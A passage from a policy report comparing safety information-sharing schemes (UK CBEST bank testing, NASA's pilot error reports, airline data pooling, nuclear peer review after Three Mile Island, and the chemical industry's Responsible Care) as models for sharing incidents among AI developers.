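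The 2025 exercise also shows why testers should try to break in as well as ask questions. The firms rated their own ability to collect and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat their targets in every area. A firm can be good at this and still have poor defences, so the ratings don't contradict the test results. But a supervisor who saw only the ratings would not have learned about the passwords in spreadsheets.

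Many of these weaknesses are old. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* "again" stressed the basic practices that prevent common incidents. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks had left systems unpatched although they use the CVE catalogue. This suggests that telling banks about a weakness is often not enough to get it fixed. Publication may still have some effect, since the firms tested may differ from year to year and other banks may have quietly fixed the problems after reading about them. Outsiders cannot tell, because the authorities don't publish results by firm.

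The reports also take time. The authorities had published the findings for 2025 by 21 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). If testers found a weakness at one bank in February 2025, other banks relying on the report would have read about it about 11 months later. This delay is acceptable for bad password habits, which change slowly, but far too long for a new method of attack.

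A pooled report on AI models would hide the developers' identities less well, because there are few developers. Supervisors can also press the banks in CBEST to carry out their repair plans, a power that UK AISI and the American institute lack.

### What a second bank would learn

Suppose a caller pretends to be a bank employee and persuades the bank's helpdesk to reset a password. The table shows what a second bank might learn from each channel if it takes part and the first bank reports the attack.

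| Channel | What the second bank learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | What the caller said and how the first bank responded, without its name | When FS-ISAC issues an alert |
| AIS | Internet addresses the attacker used after getting in | Almost at once after the first bank submits them |
| JCDC | Answers to its questions, from analysts at CISA or other companies | When someone is free to answer |
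| CBEST, its own test | Whether the same trick would work on its own helpdesk | During or soon after the test |
| CBEST, the yearly report | That such tricks have worked on helpdesks elsewhere | Up to a year or more later |

The FS-ISAC alert is probably the most useful on the day of the attack, because it lets the second bank tell its helpdesk staff what to listen for. AIS could help if the attacker reused the same internet addresses, but it could not prevent the phone call. JCDC would be most useful if the attack was unusual and nobody yet understood it.

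Only CBEST tests the second bank itself, which gives the bank evidence about its own security and gives its supervisor specific weaknesses to follow up. The full results stay with the bank, its testers and the authorities, while competitors get a summary. A competitor can learn from the summary that it should test its helpdesk, but it has to work out for itself what a convincing caller would say.

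## Error reports among airlines and peer review among nuclear operators

American airlines and nuclear operators tell others in their own industry about their mistakes as well as outside threats. Each industry built its present system after an accident that another company had narrowly avoided. In both cases, people knew about the danger beforehand, but no clear warning reached the crew or operators who needed it.

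### Two warnings that stopped short

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington when it hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 miles out, without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although the chart set a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route. This account comes from *Boeing 727-231*, by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs the controllers.

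Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and missed the mountain. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, identifies the airline as United. After landing, the crew looked at the chart and realised their mistake. They told United through a new programme that let pilots report errors anonymously and without punishment.

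The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described what happened next in its report, republished by the FAA (2022). The airline spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower and believed afterwards that controllers would give this clearance closer to the airport and usually watch the flights on radar. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice to check every minimum altitude before descending. The magazine Aviation Safety notes that the warning went no further because airlines had no good way to alert the rest of the industry.

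United's conclusion was reasonable if one crew had simply misread a chart. But how pilots read a chart on the ground, knowing that someone has just misread it, is a poor guide to what a crew will do in turbulence after an ambiguous instruction.

The FAA had also heard about the problem from others. The Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote in July 1970 that confusion over such clearances could end in disaster. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, then cancelled it six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. Other witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

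The nuclear accident began on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure and failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. A gauge also suggested that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and much of the reactor core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that if the operators had not cut back the pumps, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

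Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the pumps in September 1977, after the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been damaged. The table shows how far the warnings before each accident spread.

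| Date | Who gave the warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 onwards | US Air Force | At the FAA, which was still exchanging letters about it in December 1974 |
| July 1970 | TWA | At the FAA, after a temporary notice to controllers |
| October 1974 | United crew | With United's own crews and the Dulles tower |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse incident | At Babcock & Wilcox and the nuclear regulator, which both investigated it |
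| January 1978 | An official at the nuclear regulator | Inside the regulator |
| April 1978 | Engineer at another power company | At Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply |

The President's Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the company had not told its customers. Like Irregular, the contractor that built hacking tests for several AI developers, Babcock & Wilcox was in a position to warn every customer as soon as one had trouble.

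A warning sent to Three Mile Island might still not have reached the operators. Analysts without nuclear training sorted the reports from other plants. The reports sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the man in the training department who was supposed to review them often left them for several more months. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

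### Why pilots report to NASA

From 30 April 1975, five months after the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report unsafe conditions. But a pilot who admitted an error would be telling the agency that could suspend his licence. The FAA recognised that its role as enforcer "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

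Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet too high and passes close to another aircraft. She fills in a NASA form, online or on paper, describing what happened and why she thinks it did. A strip on the form holds her name and contact details. The analyst who reads the report may be a retired controller or a working pilot, and can call her if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to her and keeps no copy. The analyst also removes anything in the text that would identify her or anyone else involved, and the report goes into a database that anyone can search.

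The returned strip lets her prove that she reported without NASA having to keep her name. If the FAA learns about her climb from its own radar, it can still investigate and find that she broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unfit to fly;
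- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she reported to NASA within ten days of the event, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports that would identify anyone, and not to use the reports to punish people. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached. Without this exception, a pilot could use the system to confess to a crime and have the evidence anonymised. But it also means the system protects people who report near misses much better than those who report events in which somebody was hurt. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

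Pilots had a good reason to use the system, and they did. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them. NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* now gives a rate of over 10,000 reports a month and a total of more than 2.3 million, but only about 8,150 safety alerts over the whole period. That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. NASA may have counted alerts differently in 1976. Many reports now probably describe well-known hazards, and some pilots probably file mainly to get the strip.

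The reports explain why people make mistakes, which radar cannot do. They are a poor guide to how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report theirs. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* points out that NASA does not check whether the reports are true. NASA passes them on to organisations that can investigate.

### A neutral host for flight data

An airliner's recorders store its speed, altitude and cockpit warnings, so they can capture problems that pilots don't notice and therefore can't report. Since 2007, American airlines have pooled such data, along with reports from their own staff, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA funds it, but it is hosted by MITRE, a non-profit that also runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

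An airline can compare its own record with the industry average, but it can't look up a competitor's. The FAA sees the combined results but not a named airline's raw data. Its rules also prevent it from using recorder data from approved airline programmes to punish anyone, except for crimes and deliberate violations. A board with members from the FAA and the industry decides what the analysts study.

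Suppose 20 airlines each make 1,000 landings a year at an airport among hills, and each records two warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground. Each airline would probably attribute its two warnings to pilot error. But MITRE sees all 40 warnings, and 36 of them came at the same bend in the approach, so the fault is probably in the route or the chart. In 1974 United had only one crew's report, and mistook a problem with the procedure for a crew error.

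Another group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), decides what to do about such findings. Government and industry set it up in the late 1990s to meet a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. The FAA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions belong to it. Specialists review past accidents of one type, list everything that went wrong and propose remedies. They score each remedy by how many of those accidents it would probably have prevented and how practical it is. CAST's members then agree on the best ones and divide up the work. For the bend in the approach, the FAA might redraw the route while the airlines brief their crews. A year later, the pooled data would show whether the warnings had become rarer.

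Members follow the plan voluntarily. This works because the organisations that agree to a remedy are mostly the ones that have to carry it out, and they don't need to wait years for a new regulation. The regulator also takes part in the discussions and can make a remedy compulsory.

The FAA claims that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the figure does not measure what CAST achieved alone. There was no similar group of airlines outside the scheme for comparison. Technology also made a large difference. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA credits this device and its successor with helping to reduce crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights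 to less than one in 20 million. CAST also promoted the more advanced successor, which makes it even harder to separate CAST's contribution from that of the technology.

From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a run that long than for a short one. An industry that averages one fatal crash every two years has about a 14 per cent chance of going four years without any, but only about a 0.03 per cent chance of going 16. Flying did become much safer, and sharing data probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

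### The collision near Washington in January 2025

Those years ended on 29 January 2025, when a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Airways describes the accident as a sign of the risk in busy airspace that different kinds of aircraft share.

Controllers and airlines had recorded many near misses there. The NTSB later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to the path of landing aircraft, for not regularly reviewing the route and the available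 data, and for not acting on earlier recommendations.

The warnings of 1974 went no further partly because pilots were afraid to report and airlines had nowhere to send what they learned. In 2025 the FAA already had the records, and only the FAA could move the route, so neither of those was the main problem. Within weeks of the accident it closed that stretch to most helicopters, so it could have done the same earlier.

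The FAA had also been slow to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, though the NTSB had long urged it to. In a simulation of the accident, this equipment would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

A fixed rule could have helped, such as one requiring the FAA to review the route and publish its decision after ten of the most serious encounters in a year. At two a month, the airport would have reached that number about five months after October 2021. The FAA might still have left the route where it was, but an official would have had to sign the decision and give reasons.

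### Inspections by colleagues from other nuclear plants

The nuclear industry tried to make sure that companies acted on the safety warnings they received. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its staff read reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant, pick out the serious ones and send recommendations to the other plants. INPO's inspectors later ask each plant what it has done about the recommendations.

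An INPO team inspects each plant about every two years and stays for roughly two weeks. It includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies. The team watches people work, goes through maintenance records and questions managers. The members on loan know from experience at their own plants which answers to distrust, and they take useful ideas home. At the end, INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the rating with the company's chief executive.

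INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of the other nuclear companies at an annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the effect in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study based largely on interviews and INPO's own documents. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who understand what the rating means. They also have a reason to care, since an accident at his plant could lead to the closure of theirs, and the book's title refers to this dependence.

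Financial incentives add to the pressure from embarrassment. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when setting premiums. Because the companies own the insurer, they would all help pay for an accident at the worst plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a company or shut down its reactor, and Rees thought that INPO depended on this threat. A company might ignore criticism from its peers if it had no consequences, but it would be unwise to ignore criticism that government inspectors were likely to repeat. INPO keeps its findings secret from the public, but the NRC can read its reports at the plants, and the two bodies have an agreement on how they work together.

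American reactors became more reliable in these years. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and one or two a year by the early 1990s. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and outsiders cannot compare INPO's ratings with what happened afterwards at each plant.

It was also easier for these companies to be open with each other than it would be for AI developers. In the 1980s, most American electricity companies sold power only in their own area, at prices set by state officials, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania to run its reactor better. The engineers who visited each other's plants were more like colleagues than commercial rivals.

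### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was the hardest test of INPO's influence in its first decade. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, according to Rees, and the company's leaders had done little about it. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

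The company then proposed a recovery plan in which it put much of the blame on the operators. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the operators' conduct was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and he held senior management responsible. The company's chief executive and its president both left within months. The plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

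INPO deserves credit for helping to remove the head of a member company, which few industry bodies have ever done. But its private warnings had failed for years, and worked only after the regulator had closed the plant, when the company was losing money every day and needed its peers' support to reopen. This fits Rees's view that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's power.

INPO did worse at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor's lid found a hole in it about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through some six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did.

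The acid had taken years to do this. Inspectors from INPO and other plants had visited during that time, and NRC inspectors worked at the site every day, but none of them stopped it. Workers had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, but the company did not clean the lid completely and look underneath.

Another warning came in early 2001, when the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same part of a similar reactor. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next scheduled shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to save the company money had influenced this decision.

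The information about Oconee reached Davis-Besse in good time, unlike the earlier information about Davis-Besse, which never reached Three Mile Island. But FirstEnergy had a commercial reason to delay acting on it, and neither its peers nor the regulator got it to act promptly. Visiting reviewers are good at noticing sloppy work, but they are less likely to find damage beneath deposits that the plant's own staff tolerate. As fellow engineers, they may also assume that such deposits are harmless. The plant stayed shut for two years, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time.

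Executives may speak more freely because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, but confidentiality also meant that residents and investors could not see how INPO had judged Davis-Besse or ask why its inspectors had missed the damage.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies also risked being harmed by each other's accidents. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the whole industry collapsed. In the late 1980s, the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and talking to nearby residents.

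In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed about 3,600 chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American law requires plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted these amounts by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Most of the companies did not belong to the association, so the study had a comparison group, which CAST lacks.

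Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to take part in Responsible Care, as were large companies with well-known names. The industry became cleaner during these years, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions. In those years, the association relied on members' own accounts of their progress, did not publish how each was doing, and did not expel companies that fell short. A heavy polluter could therefore join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little. Conscientious members also had less incentive to improve, because customers and neighbours could not tell them apart from the others.

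The threat of expulsion would affect such a company much as the risk of exposure affects a developer that hides an incident. Suppose the company values the reputation it gains from membership at 10 points and the burden of making real improvements at 3. It then does better by improving if doing nothing carries more than a 30 per cent chance of expulsion. With no expulsions, the company will improve only if it has some other reason to.

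The association had hoped that the companies' shared values and peer pressure would be enough. Nuclear executives feel that pressure too, but they also know each other's ratings, pay insurance premiums that depend partly on those ratings, and have a regulator that can close their plants. Responsible Care's members mostly couldn't see who was failing, so it was hard for them to pressure anyone.

The study measured toxic releases, not accidents, which Bhopal had made the industry's most urgent problem, so members might have become safer in ways that pollution figures don't capture. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. King and Lenox adjusted for size, branch and earlier pollution, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between members and other companies. The association later stopped relying on members' word, and since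 the mid-2000s it has required them to have outside auditors certify how they manage health, safety and the environment.
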